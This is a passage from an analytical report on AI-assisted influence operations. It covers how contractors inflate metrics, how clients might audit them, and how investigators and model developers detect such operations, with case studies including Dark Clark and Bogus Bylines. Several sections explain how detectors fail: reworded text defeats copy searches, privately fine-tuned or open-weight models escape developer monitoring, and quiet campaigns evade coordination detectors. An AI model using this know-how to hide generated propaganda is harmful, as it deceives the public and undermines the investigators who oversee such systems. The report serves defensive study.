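Chinese operators have used ChatGPT to describe their own work. OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) covers a network that wrote comments against a Taiwanese video game, a Pakistani activist and others. The operators used the same accounts to draft a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. One user said they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI could not confirm this, so the case is state-linked. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reported that the network's behaviour matched the review, and that another Chinese operation had used ChatGPT to make marketing materials for its work.

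The review seems to have described the procedure honestly, but the network's results would have been easy to oversell by reporting only likes and views. Two of its TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, and its main account's tweets typically had about 10,000 views each. But most of the comments on these posts came from the network itself, and OpenAI suspected that the likes and views might be inauthentic too. The network's two Facebook pages had no followers.

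OpenAI's June 2026 investigation found something similar at a private Chinese technology company that probably worked for provincial governments. No order or payment has come to light, so this case is also state-linked. The company's staff posed as Americans who blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and used ChatGPT to polish their work reports. One report on Facebook recommended building lifelike personas, combining ordinary posts with advertisements, and testing different topics and audiences. This is sensible marketing advice and might well reassure a client, but a model can make a plan look professional whether or not the campaign works. OpenAI found no evidence that this campaign spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own activity.

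### Auditing with the same models

The client can buy these models too. The official in charge of the port campaign used to check only the number of comments, but could now have a model translate each one, compare it with the agreed themes and pick out near-duplicates. At late-2026 prices for a small model, checking 10,000 short comments would cost about 60 cents.

He would not even need to check them all. Suppose 5% of the comments in the agency's report never appeared online. If he picked 100 links at random and opened each one, the chance of finding at least one missing comment would be

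1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

Requiring links would have closed a large gap in verification in Zhanggong, where many posts were reported without them. This check needs almost no technology, so an office that doesn't make it probably has some reason other than cost.

An audit can show that a comment exists and makes the right argument, but only the platform has good information about who saw it. Replies are a poor substitute for that information. In the network that attacked the Taiwanese game, a main account would post a comment and a series of other accounts would reply to it, so an auditor who counted replies would have given the network credit for replying to itself. The auditor could look for accounts created on the same day or replies that arrived in a burst, but the agency can run the same tests on its own accounts before submitting its report and fix whatever they reveal.

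No public case shows a state client auditing its contractors in this way. The users with apparent links to Chinese public security asked ChatGPT to propose a similar system, but for watching the public. It would collect posts by "key persons", store them, analyse videos and send warnings. Much the same software could check whether a contractor's posts were online and whether anyone had noticed them.

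### Paying for outcomes

A client could avoid the problem of padded counts by paying only for outcomes, if it could measure them. Scammers who use the same methods can measure their outcomes by the money they take in, but influence operations have no equivalent measure. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, workers used ChatGPT to write daily reports that listed each victim and the amount they expected to extract. Their bosses could compare these estimates with the money that arrived.

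The nearest equivalent would be an experiment. The ministry could run the port campaign in half of the neighbouring country's towns, chosen at random, and then ask people in all of them about the treaty. If opinion is evenly divided and the campaign moves it by two percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.02² = 9,800 people in each group.

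At an assumed $5 an interview, the survey would cost $98,000, more than 16 times the agency's monthly fee. The actual cost would be higher, because people in the same town tend to have similar opinions, so the survey would need more interviews. A client that spends $12 million a year, as the Internet Research Agency's funder did, could afford such a test occasionally, but it makes no sense for a $6,000 contract. Cheap text may even widen the gap between the cost of a campaign and the cost of finding out whether it worked.

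Cheaper measures of results are easier to fake. An agency that earns $3 a visitor could buy automated visits for far less, so the ministry would have to tell human visitors from automated ones before paying. Placement in an established outlet is harder to fake.

OpenAI found that a ChatGPT user in one state-linked operation, probably run from Russia, received detailed edits and feedback in Russian on the operation's articles. The user attributed these to a manager. The resulting articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. Many appeared on African news websites, including that of South Africa's Sunday Independent, under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who does not seem to exist. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline. The operation's Facebook pages did much worse. One had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. Perhaps the operation got its articles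 placed because its manager paid attention to placement, although gaining followers on Facebook may simply have been harder.

### Bringing the work in-house

If a model can write what a contractor's staff used to write, a government may decide to do without the contractor. The ministry behind the port campaign would still need accounts and someone who knew how to run them, but it could pay once for that knowledge instead of paying for posts every month.

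BlackCore, an Israeli influence-for-hire company, appears to have sold this kind of knowledge in Angola. *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (Citizen Lab, University of Toronto, 2026) describes a training programme in which Angolan government employees launched an influence operation under supervision. The course began on 19 January 2026 and lasted more than 14 weeks, according to Antipov's summary, *Фейки, боты и «правильные» комментарии. BlackCore превратила информационные операции в B2B-сервис* (2026). It covered storytelling, copywriting, and managing web traffic and social media. Students also ran real campaigns and reviewed the results.

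Their main outlet was Agita News, an invented news page they promoted through Facebook groups and fake personas, some with faces probably generated by AI. A spreadsheet called "FB Activity" recorded the date and link of each post, the page, the groups to share it in next and the persona responsible. Citizen Lab confirmed with high confidence that two of the five names in it were fake. One Agita News post approached 200,000 views, and some deceptive posts received about 20,000 reactions, with a few later nearing 50,000.

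Citizen Lab could not identify the participants or directly confirm that the course took place, but it compared an internal BlackCore report with existing accounts and pages and judged the training very likely. France's VIGINUM had already found a BlackCore web address that referred to training for the Angolan government, as Rafael Marques de Morais notes in allAfrica's *Angola's 'Fake News' Law Reveals a Fear of the Truth* (2026). VIGINUM also identified 48 Facebook accounts that promoted the government and the ruling party, but could not say who sponsored them. Nobody has published an order or a payment, so the Angolan case counts as state-linked. TRT World reported that VIGINUM also could not identify a sponsor for BlackCore's activity during the French municipal elections of March 2026, so that case counts as commercial with an unknown client.

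A training contract gives the seller something different to exaggerate. BlackCore had no quota of posts to pad, but it had to show that its students were learning, and high view counts are good evidence of that. The company may also have known how to produce them. In August 2026 Meta described an Israeli network that used helper accounts to create activity around its main posts and increase their reach, which its operators called the "Mother-Child" method. The helper accounts posted AI-written comments that suited the context. Citizen Lab thinks BlackCore probably ran the network, so some of the reactions in Angola may have come from similar accounts.

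An official who runs the accounts can look at their statistics instead of relying on an agency's summary. He can see where followers live and which posts brought them in. But he gives up some deniability, since the people posting are on the government's payroll. His own superiors will also still want numbers. The officials in Zhanggong had no contractor and still sent copies of their comments to their superiors to claim credit.

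### Why an official might prefer a flattering report

The official who manages the contract may not want the truth about the contractor's work, although the analysis so far has assumed that the ministry wants it and struggles to get it. Like Sofia Zakharova, the Russian official who dealt with the Social Design Agency, this official is spending the state's money and has superiors to satisfy.

Suppose a $500 audit would show that four fifths of the port campaign's views came from the agency's own accounts. A shopkeeper who had bought the campaign with his own money would pay for the audit. The official is safer not ordering it, because he would then have to tell the minister that he had approved several worthless invoices, or hide the result and hope nobody else found out. The agency is also safer without an audit, so the two parties who know most about the campaign both have a reason not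 to check. Only somebody above the official would gain from checking, and in a secret programme few people above him may know that the contract exists.

Models make this arrangement more comfortable for officials. Passing on a clumsy report full of repeated phrases might once have embarrassed an official, but if the report is polished, he can say he had no reason to doubt it. This is an argument from incentives, and leaked documents seldom show why an official accepted a number. He might believe it, or he might want the campaign mainly to show loyalty, for which a large count is enough. The Social Design Agency's inflated reports fit any of these explanations.

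Officials do sometimes record bad results. OpenAI reports that a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement, whose operation was in-house and state-directed, noted that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. According to the user, platforms also removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Sanae Takaichi within the first few days. The unit may have considered 150 successes a respectable total. But anyone who received the update could work out that nearly all the posts had failed, which the count of 50,000 alone would not have shown.

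## What cheap text does to detection

The Chinese police unit's campaign against Sanae Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts within days. Outsiders don't know what exposed them, but investigators generally have three kinds of evidence: the text, the behaviour of the accounts and websites that carry it, and the requests an operator sends to a hosted model. Cheap text makes wording a weaker clue and leaves much of the behaviour unchanged. Generating the text also creates the requests, which did not exist when people did all the writing.

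### Why copying gave paid commentators away

Paid commentators used to copy much of their text. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, explain this with principal-agent theory, which economists also apply to contractors. Commentators who don't care about the cause save effort by posting the same message from several accounts, and their employer can't easily check how much work went into each persona. Volunteers in a genuine movement also share messages, but they tend to vary the wording and share them over a longer period.

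The researchers tested this on campaigns from many countries that Twitter had exposed by February 2021, and on a state-directed South Korean campaign that Twitter had missed. They linked two accounts if both posted the same text within a minute of each other, or if they retweeted the same message within a minute of each other at least ten times. In campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets, this rule caught an average of 74% of the accounts. It flagged more than 80% of the state-linked Internet Research Agency's American accounts and about 1% of comparable ordinary users.

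Twitter may have found some of these campaigns by a similar method, which would make the results look better than they are. The same pattern appeared in the South Korean case, which is a cleaner test because the account names came from secret service agents' laptops.

A language model can reword a message for each channel, which removes most of the reason to copy and paste. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how this affects detection by inserting invented campaigns into real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. Because they had invented the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels each one used. A search for identical text found the copy-and-paste campaigns perfectly, but did no better than chance once a model had reworded the messages.

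Comparing meanings worked much better. The researchers used software that turns English and Russian sentences into lists of numbers, which are similar when the sentences have similar meanings. It detected every campaign in which each channel pushed the message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

Names and figures also tend to survive rewriting. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) uses this to find rewritten news reports. If E(r) is the set of names, numbers and quotations in a later report and E(o) is the set in an earlier one, the later report's novelty is

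N = (number of items in E(r) but not in E(o)) ÷ (number of items in E(r)).

The method flags a report as a copy if N is below 0.4. A report with ten such items, three of them new, scores 0.3 and is flagged no matter how differently it is worded. This would work for a site like DC Weekly, whose rewritten articles kept the facts and quotations of the originals. But the score can't distinguish a report that a minister confirmed something from a report that the minister denied it. It also can't distinguish propaganda from an honest newspaper's rewrite of a news agency story.

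### Why most of a good detector's flags can be wrong

Other software tries to recognise machine writing directly. Its results depend heavily on how rare the target is. Suppose 1,000 posts out of a million belong to an operation, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags 990 posts correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so the share of its flags that are right is

990 ÷ (990 + 9,990) ≈ 9%.

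This example still overstates how well detection would work, because it assumes that only the operation uses AI. If ordinary people wrote a fifth of their posts with a model, a detector of machine writing with the same error rates would flag about 206,000 posts by ordinary people. Only one in 209 flagged posts would come from the operation.

Detectors also lose accuracy on the kinds of text that operators are likely to publish. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 social media posts on 11 controversial topics. Detectors could recognise the posts when the defender knew the model and had access to it, as research usually assumes. They did much worse when the attacker had given a model extra training and kept it private. *ARB* (2026) found that detectors lose more accuracy when a model rewrites human text than when it rewrites its own. Several fake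 news networks rewrite real journalism, so this weakness matters more for detecting them than for detecting an operation that generates every article from scratch.

Checking several posts from each account helps. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to an operation, each account has two posts, and the detector flags an account only if it flags both. If its errors were independent, it would catch 980 of the operation's accounts and wrongly flag about 100 others, so about 91% of its flags would be right. Real errors are not independent, since a person whose formal style sets off the detector once will probably set it off again. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) takes a more elaborate approach, running two text detectors on all of a user's posts and combining the average, spread and extremes of the scores with information about the user's behaviour.

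Published accuracy figures for bot detectors warrant some caution. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that tests often exaggerate performance by comparing bots with randomly chosen users, who are easy to tell apart from bots. Very active real users would be harder to distinguish. Detectors trained on one election or platform also often fail on another.

### A leaked checklist on a French news site

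Mistakes in published text can be better evidence than a detector's score. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news outlets. The French agency VIGINUM and Recorded Future's research team had already attributed the sites to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for inventing scandals. The study documents no order or payment for the articles, so they count as state-linked. The study compares them with 2,385 articles on similar subjects that journalists wrote for 12 French news sources in the same period, December 2024 to December 2025.

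The researchers had a language model read the fake sites' articles and look for leaked instructions. It found traces on 50 of the 84 sites:

| Type of leak | Articles |
|---|---|
| Remarks about the task or the source text | 115 |
| A claimed identity, such as an expert with over 30 years' experience | 81 |
| Stray English | 42 |

Together these make up 9% of the collection. The researchers did not check the results against human judgements, so the counts are approximate. Some of the stray English, such as an invitation to subscribe by email, may have come from website software.

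The most revealing leak was a ten-point checklist at the top of an article about Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It showed how the model had followed each instruction. The model had to rewrite an existing article in French without mentioning other media, to condemn Emmanuel Macron, Volodymyr Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership, and to write positively about Vladimir Putin. The resulting article praises Putin's "clear-sighted and objective vision".

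Instructions like these should affect the whole collection, and several of the expected effects appeared. On average, 11% of the sentences in a fake site's article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the real news, which fits the order to leave out other media. The fake articles were also more subjective and more negative, and they became more negative towards the end according to one sentiment model's scores. These differences alone don't show that a model wrote the articles, and they are much weaker evidence than the leaks, because human propagandists may write the same way and the study did not include any for comparison.

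The sites also reused sentences. After the researchers removed duplicates, nearly 10% of the fake articles still shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the real ones. The operators had a tool that could word every article differently, but they still produced text that a conventional search for copied sentences would catch.

Icard and colleagues then tried to identify the model. Recorded Future's team had named three models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family as the likeliest candidates. The researchers tested this with a method called RAIDAR, which assumes that a model asked to rewrite a text will change it less if a model wrote the original. They had seven models rewrite every article in both collections, using seven different prompts, and scored each rewrite as

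similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text).

The number of edits is the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, so a score of 1 means the texts are identical.

All three Llama models changed the fake sites' articles less than the real ones, as the researchers had predicted. So did Mistral and the Mistral-based Zephyr, which nobody had suspected, and the difference was largest for Mistral. Gemma changed the fake sites' articles more, and Qwen showed no significant difference. The results are consistent with the use of Llama 3 but don't rule out other models, and the researchers think Mistral models may also have been involved.

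The study gives no accuracy rate for the method because it compared group averages rather than classifying individual articles. The groups overlapped heavily. When the researchers averaged each article's scores across the seven models, the collection it came from explained only about 2% of the variation. The rewriting also took an average of 95.5 hours of processor time per model, or more than a minute per article. That is practical for studying a network investigators have already found, but too slow for searching a whole platform.

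### Accounts, websites and timing

Rewording a post doesn't change when its account was created or who hosts the website it links to. These details often follow from how an operation organises its work. Schoch and colleagues found that campaign accounts posted mostly during office hours and less on days off, whereas ordinary users were more active in the evening. This pattern will probably fade where software takes over the posting, because software can post at any hour.

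Buying or building accounts and sites in bulk leaves other patterns. Anthropic used shared hosting to trace the commercial LKM network's 70 news sites to a single account. In the state-directed campaign against Takaichi, many accounts were created in late October 2025, and the same memes appeared on several platforms. OpenAI found this activity by searching for a hashtag from the operator's status report, an awkward Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". In November, a more natural version of the phrase appeared with the same memes. One X account that used the original hashtag had earlier posted nine replies attacking the dissident Li Ying and a human rights group, which connected the new campaign to older harassment.

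Reused material can suggest that two operations are connected without proving it. OpenAI found that an X account in one state-linked Chinese operation had posted images that also appeared in another, but did not consider this enough to establish that the same people ran both. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* compared campaigns of Russian, Chinese and Iranian origin and found that those from the same country often shared web addresses. This suggested that each country's later campaign continued an earlier one.

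AI-driven accounts can also come in batches. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined 22,020 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. About 31% belonged to groups of three or more with nearly identical names, typically the same word followed by different numbers. Moltbook was not a state operation, and its users had little reason to hide that they owned several agents, so a covert campaign would presumably be less obvious.

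Coordination detectors work well only on the pattern they look for. In the Telegram experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random campaign channel above a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector that looks for near-simultaneous posting scored at least 0.95 on campaigns whose channels posted within five minutes of each other, but about 0.5 on campaigns whose posts were hours apart.

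Even comparing meanings worked poorly against quiet campaigns. When each channel pushed a vague claim once a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest of these campaigns, the detector would also have flagged about 17% of the real channels. These errors affected 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels and none of the Israeli ones, although there were only eight of those. Channels that relay the same news agencies or state media resemble each other, as do people who join the same viral trend. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes more generally that aligned activity need not come from manipulation.

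The campaigns were invented and lasted two weeks, so the exact scores may not apply to real ones. But the difference between loud and quiet campaigns matters for contractors, because an agency that must deliver thousands of comments a month can't easily run a quiet one. A quota therefore makes the agency easier to catch. A client that cares more about results than counts can let its contractor post less.

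Cheap text could also make ordinary users harder to tell apart from an operation. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which a model wrote the posts of 100 real channels. The simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than the real ones by the measure the meaning-based detector uses, and every detector failed to pick out the campaigns. The simulation exaggerates the problem because one model wrote for all the channels, but the posts of real users who rely on a few popular models may also become more alike.

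Investigators have less experience with agents that adapt to their surroundings. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts adjusted their timing and language to resemble real communities. But according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. Most of the evidence on detection therefore concerns simpler operations.

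### What model developers can see

A platform usually finds an operation after its posts have begun to circulate, but the developer of a hosted model may see it while it is still being planned. Operators also tell a model things they would not publish. Staff at the three state-directed Iranian institutions in Anthropic's investigation disguised their location but repeatedly named their employers and roles in conversations with Claude.

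Requests for help with paperwork can be just as revealing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes state-linked Chinese users who had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how the operation ran and what precautions it took. The same users asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. If contractors use models mainly to impress their clients, as the metrics view predicts, they may end up describing their operations to the company that runs the model and can read their requests.

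The developer also has the original text. The seven tweets in the state-linked Rybar network's batch shared no wording that an outsider could have searched for, but OpenAI could search for the text of each one. Such searches work only when operators publish the output largely unchanged, as many do.

Developers still depend on outside help to detect influence operations. Two of the nine influence cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 began with tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian activity in Africa, and the other from OpenAI. Banning an account may only interrupt the work. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake news in batches, with no known state client, had rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

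Anthropic can't directly track an operation after its material is published, so it relies on public evidence and information from other companies. Operators also divide their work among several models. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), they typically used ChatGPT to plan and other models to carry out those plans. One Russian user had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed to be for another company's video model. Each developer therefore sees only part of the operation, although OpenAI confirmed that one group it had disrupted also appeared in an Anthropic report.

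When an operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer sees nothing, which is why Musser expected monitoring to add little to a large operation's costs. OpenAI learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead only because the user came back with a status report, and a more careful user would have left no such trace. Dawkins and colleagues found posts from privately trained models the hardest to recognise, so in these cases investigators may have to rely almost entirely on behaviour.

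### More mistakes and more work

An operation that publishes more has more chances to make a mistake. If one post in 1,000 contains a leaked instruction, 100 posts have about a 10% chance of containing at least one leak, and 10,000 posts are nearly certain to. Real mistakes are less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. If the leaks in the French articles had fallen at random, a typical site with 25 articles would have had about a 90% chance of containing one. Only 60% of the sites contained one, partly because most of the claimed identities were on a single site.

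A larger operation also makes the detector's flags more reliable in the base-rate example. If 10,000 of the million posts belong to the operation instead of 1,000, the detector flags 9,900 posts correctly and 9,900 wrongly, so half its flags are correct instead of 9%. But reviewers then have 19,800 flags to check instead of 10,980, which at two minutes each takes 660 hours instead of 366.

Investigators don't have to check every post, though. Once they have connected a network through its hosting or a reused account, a platform can remove hundreds of accounts together, so their workload depends more on the number of separate operations than on the number of posts. An established contractor that uses cheap text to publish ten times as much probably becomes easier to find. But if cheap text leads to ten times as many small operations, investigators have to find each one separately, and each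 leaves fewer clues. The volume view predicts both, so the overall effect on detection depends on how much of the extra text comes from newcomers.

Some operations, such as the state-linked Operation Overload, also seem designed to waste investigators' time. Meanwhile, several teams that do this work have shrunk or closed. Australia's eSafety Commissioner reported in January 2024 that X had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% since Elon Musk bought the company. In the United States, the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation that April.

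It is hard to measure how many operations have escaped notice because of these cuts. A fall in the number exposed could mean that there are fewer operations, that they have moved to open-weight models, or that fewer people are looking for them.

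## What cheap text does to reach and opinion

An operation that escapes detection still has to reach readers and affect them. The evidence gets thinner at each step from output to reach, changed opinion and political consequences. Researchers have counted output well in several cases, such as the articles on DC Weekly. They know less about reach, because platforms show likes and sometimes views but don't share records of who saw a post. Evidence on opinion comes from experiments with paid participants and from two field studies of a campaign that people ran by hand. The only evidence of political consequences is incidents, such as an official denial or a politician's statement, and nobody can tell what would have happened without the operation.

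### Two field studies of a human-run campaign

Both field studies examined Twitter accounts run by the state-linked Internet Research Agency, whose staff wrote their own posts. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter regularly, once in late 2017 and again about a month later, and used Twitter data to identify who had interacted with the agency's accounts. They found no evidence that these interactions substantially changed any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour, including feelings about the other party. The agency mostly reached people who were already polarised. Those most likely to interact with its accounts were frequent users with a strong interest in politics, whose networks already leaned heavily to one side.

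The study could have missed a small effect because it covered only a month and only a minority of its modest sample had interacted with the accounts. It also began a year after the 2016 election, so it can't show how the agency affected that election.

Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied that election, using repeated surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users. They counted respondents as exposed to a post if an account they followed had posted or shared it, since it could then have appeared in their feed. In the last month of the campaign, respondents were exposed on average to about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans were exposed to roughly nine times as many of the Russian posts as Democrats and independents were. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to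 the Russian posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure. The average person in that 1% was exposed to about 230 times as many posts as the average person outside it (70 ÷ (30 ÷ 99)). If the agency had used a model to publish three times as much from the same accounts, and its followers had stayed the same, 70% of the additional exposure would have gone to the same 1%. More text would have reached new people only if it won new followers or if other users shared it with theirs.

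This study has gaps too, since it covers Twitter but not Facebook or Instagram, where the agency had large audiences, or the emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked. People with different levels of exposure also differed in other ways, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that. The two studies are good evidence against a large effect on ordinary Twitter users, but they provide little evidence for or against a small one.

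Field evidence of this kind is missing for the AI-assisted operations of 2025 and 2026 described here. Wack and colleagues came closest with DC Weekly, but they tested its articles on survey participants instead of following the site's visitors. The Twitter studies relied on data that became harder to get when the company ended free access to its programming interface in 2023.

### Breakout ratings and how the material travelled

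Investigators of AI-assisted operations publish Breakout ratings rather than field studies. The table lists each operation's rating alongside how it distributed its material, drawing on Anthropic's September 2026 report and several OpenAI reports from the same year. CyberScoop reported the ratings for two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes one of them, the campaign against data centres. The ratings for OpenAI's October cases come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

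| Operation | Category | Distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark, state-linked | Five | Peruvian and Polish news outlets, then a politician | Bot Mutiny |
| Central African Republic, state-directed | Four | FM radio, Telegram, local news outlets | Anthropic |
| Bogus Bylines articles, commercial with an unknown client | Four | About a dozen online outlets | Bot Mutiny |
| Rudnev campaign, commercial with an unknown client | Four (low end) | Argentine news sites, Facebook | OpenAI |
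| Rybar, state-linked | Three (top) | Its own Telegram channel, X accounts | OpenAI |
| Iranian institutions, state-directed | Three | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | Anthropic |
| United Arab Emirates, state-directed | Three | About 300 inauthentic accounts on several platforms | Anthropic |
| Bangladeshi videos, no known state client | Three | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Anthropic |
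| LKM, commercial with an unknown client | Two | About 70 fake news sites and their X accounts | Anthropic |
| Malaysian platform, commercial with an unknown client | Two | About 1,000 fake X accounts, one fake news site | Anthropic |
| Exiled Iranian opposition, not a state | Two | Its own broadcasters and social media accounts | Anthropic |
| Data Center Bandwagon, state-linked | Two | Fake Americans on several platforms | CyberScoop |
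| Bogus Bylines comments, commercial with an unknown client | Two | Social media comments | Bot Mutiny |
| Tech and Tariffs, state-linked | One | X accounts | OpenAI |
| Kenyan tweets, commercial with an unknown client | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | Anthropic |
| Russian state-media desks, state-directed | None given | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Anthropic |

All four entries in Category Four or Five got their material into news outlets. None of the operations that relied on fake accounts alone rose above Category Three. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI saw the same pattern in the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, with those that got material into real media tending to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

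But this result comes partly from how the scale is defined. Category Four requires mainstream coverage, so any operation that places an article in a newspaper will outrank one that posts on X, however many people saw either. The exiled Iranian opposition had television, satellite radio and shortwave radio, but it stayed in Category Two because it distributed its material through its own media.

Evidence from outside the scale is more useful. Most content in Anthropic's nine cases drew little or no authentic engagement. State media gave the widest reach, but that reach is mostly inferred from the outlets' size. The published texts that Anthropic could match to Claude ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that went out on air. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' output had come from Claude.

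### Dark Clark

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two operations with much wider reach than most. The company named the Russian one Dark Clark after Mia Clark, the invented head of a research platform called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region.

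The operators used the Clark identity to hire real researchers in Latin America for the center, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Most of the center's material seems to have come from them. OpenAI found more than 60 articles, many containing original research, whereas the Burke Institute copied its articles. OpenAI inferred that the operators controlled the center because the operators' reports discussed pay scales and hiring and firing decisions, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

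The operation also produced forgeries. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they used an email address that appeared to belong to Lima's education authority to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian newspaper Extra reported that one such event took place. A Polish outlet then wrote about it, and in response a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera (NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

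Other fakes drew official responses. Johnson lists a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine, and fake audio clips of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it.

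OpenAI did not attribute the operation to a Russian state body, so it counts as state-linked. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, the Russian influence network, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, including a false story that President Javier Milei of Argentina had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. The two groups could be the same, or one could have been claiming the other's work. Lautman reports that OpenAI could not determine which.

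### What text contributed to Dark Clark

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. Antoniuk reports that they did use it for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the internal reports exaggerated successes or took credit for events the operators had nothing to do with.

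The metrics view predicts this pattern of use, yet it appeared in the operation with the widest reach of any OpenAI had disrupted. Operators can pad a report and also run an effective forgery, as the Dubai apartment hoax also suggests. They may also have produced campaign material with other models, which OpenAI would not have seen.

Cheap text still seems to have mattered little to the hoax in Peru. It depended on one official-looking email, which a competent Spanish speaker could have written in an hour. The schools complied because of who appeared to have sent it. The story spread because the event gave reporters something real to cover and Poles and Ukrainians had been arguing about Bandera for decades. A thousand more emails might have produced a few more events, or led a head teacher to call the education authority and end the hoax.

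The Category Five rating rests on the politician's reaction. That reaction shows that the story travelled from Lima to the European Parliament, but not how many people in Peru or Poland heard it, or whether any of them changed their minds about Ukraine. A far-right politician who proposes a ban on Bandera's admirers probably disliked them already, so the operation may have given him an occasion to speak without changing his opinion.

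Official denials are even weaker evidence of persuasion, because officials have reasons to answer small rumours as well as big ones. Johnson treats denials and fact-checks as signs that a story has become too big for the authorities to ignore, and sometimes they are. But if a false report that the water is about to run out spreads during protests, a government has good reason to deny it before people start filling their bathtubs. The denial shows that somebody in government heard the rumour and thought silence was riskier than a response. To know whether the public believed the rumour, researchers would need a survey or records of a sudden rise in water use.

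### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to draft emails pitching them to editors. It submitted the articles under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or syndicated between July 2025 and October 2026 at about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The activity looked like the work of a commercial contractor, but OpenAI could not identify it, so the case counts as commercial with an unknown client.

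Some placements were easier to get than others. One of the invented journalists appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can post and staff do not review posts before publication. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, was a more valuable target. It published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to NBC News figures that NPR cites, and later took down their author pages.

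Text mattered here because an editor read it first and could reject it. Darren Linvill, whose research group helped expose DC Weekly, told NPR that AI gave the operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. This is the best real case for the quality view. The volume was low, at fewer than seven articles a month, or about one for each invented author. Writers with good English who knew what editors wanted could have produced that many by hand.

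The case also suggests that generated text can help operators with distribution. A good pitch email can win a placement, and a small outlet that accepts unpaid articles may require little else. This complicates a common argument, which OpenAI's Ben Nimmo made in May 2024 when he said that AI didn't help operators with their main challenge, getting material in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). His point still holds for followers and radio frequencies. The operators of the Burke Institute similarly tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting platforms, according to Meta's investigation, as described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

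Nobody outside the operation knows how many editors turned the articles down. The placements would suggest that AI text worked very well if the operators sent 200 pitches, but that outlets screened out most of the articles if they sent 20,000. Linvill's judgement about the language is plausible, but it is hard to estimate how much AI added without knowing the number of rejections or how pitches written by people fared.

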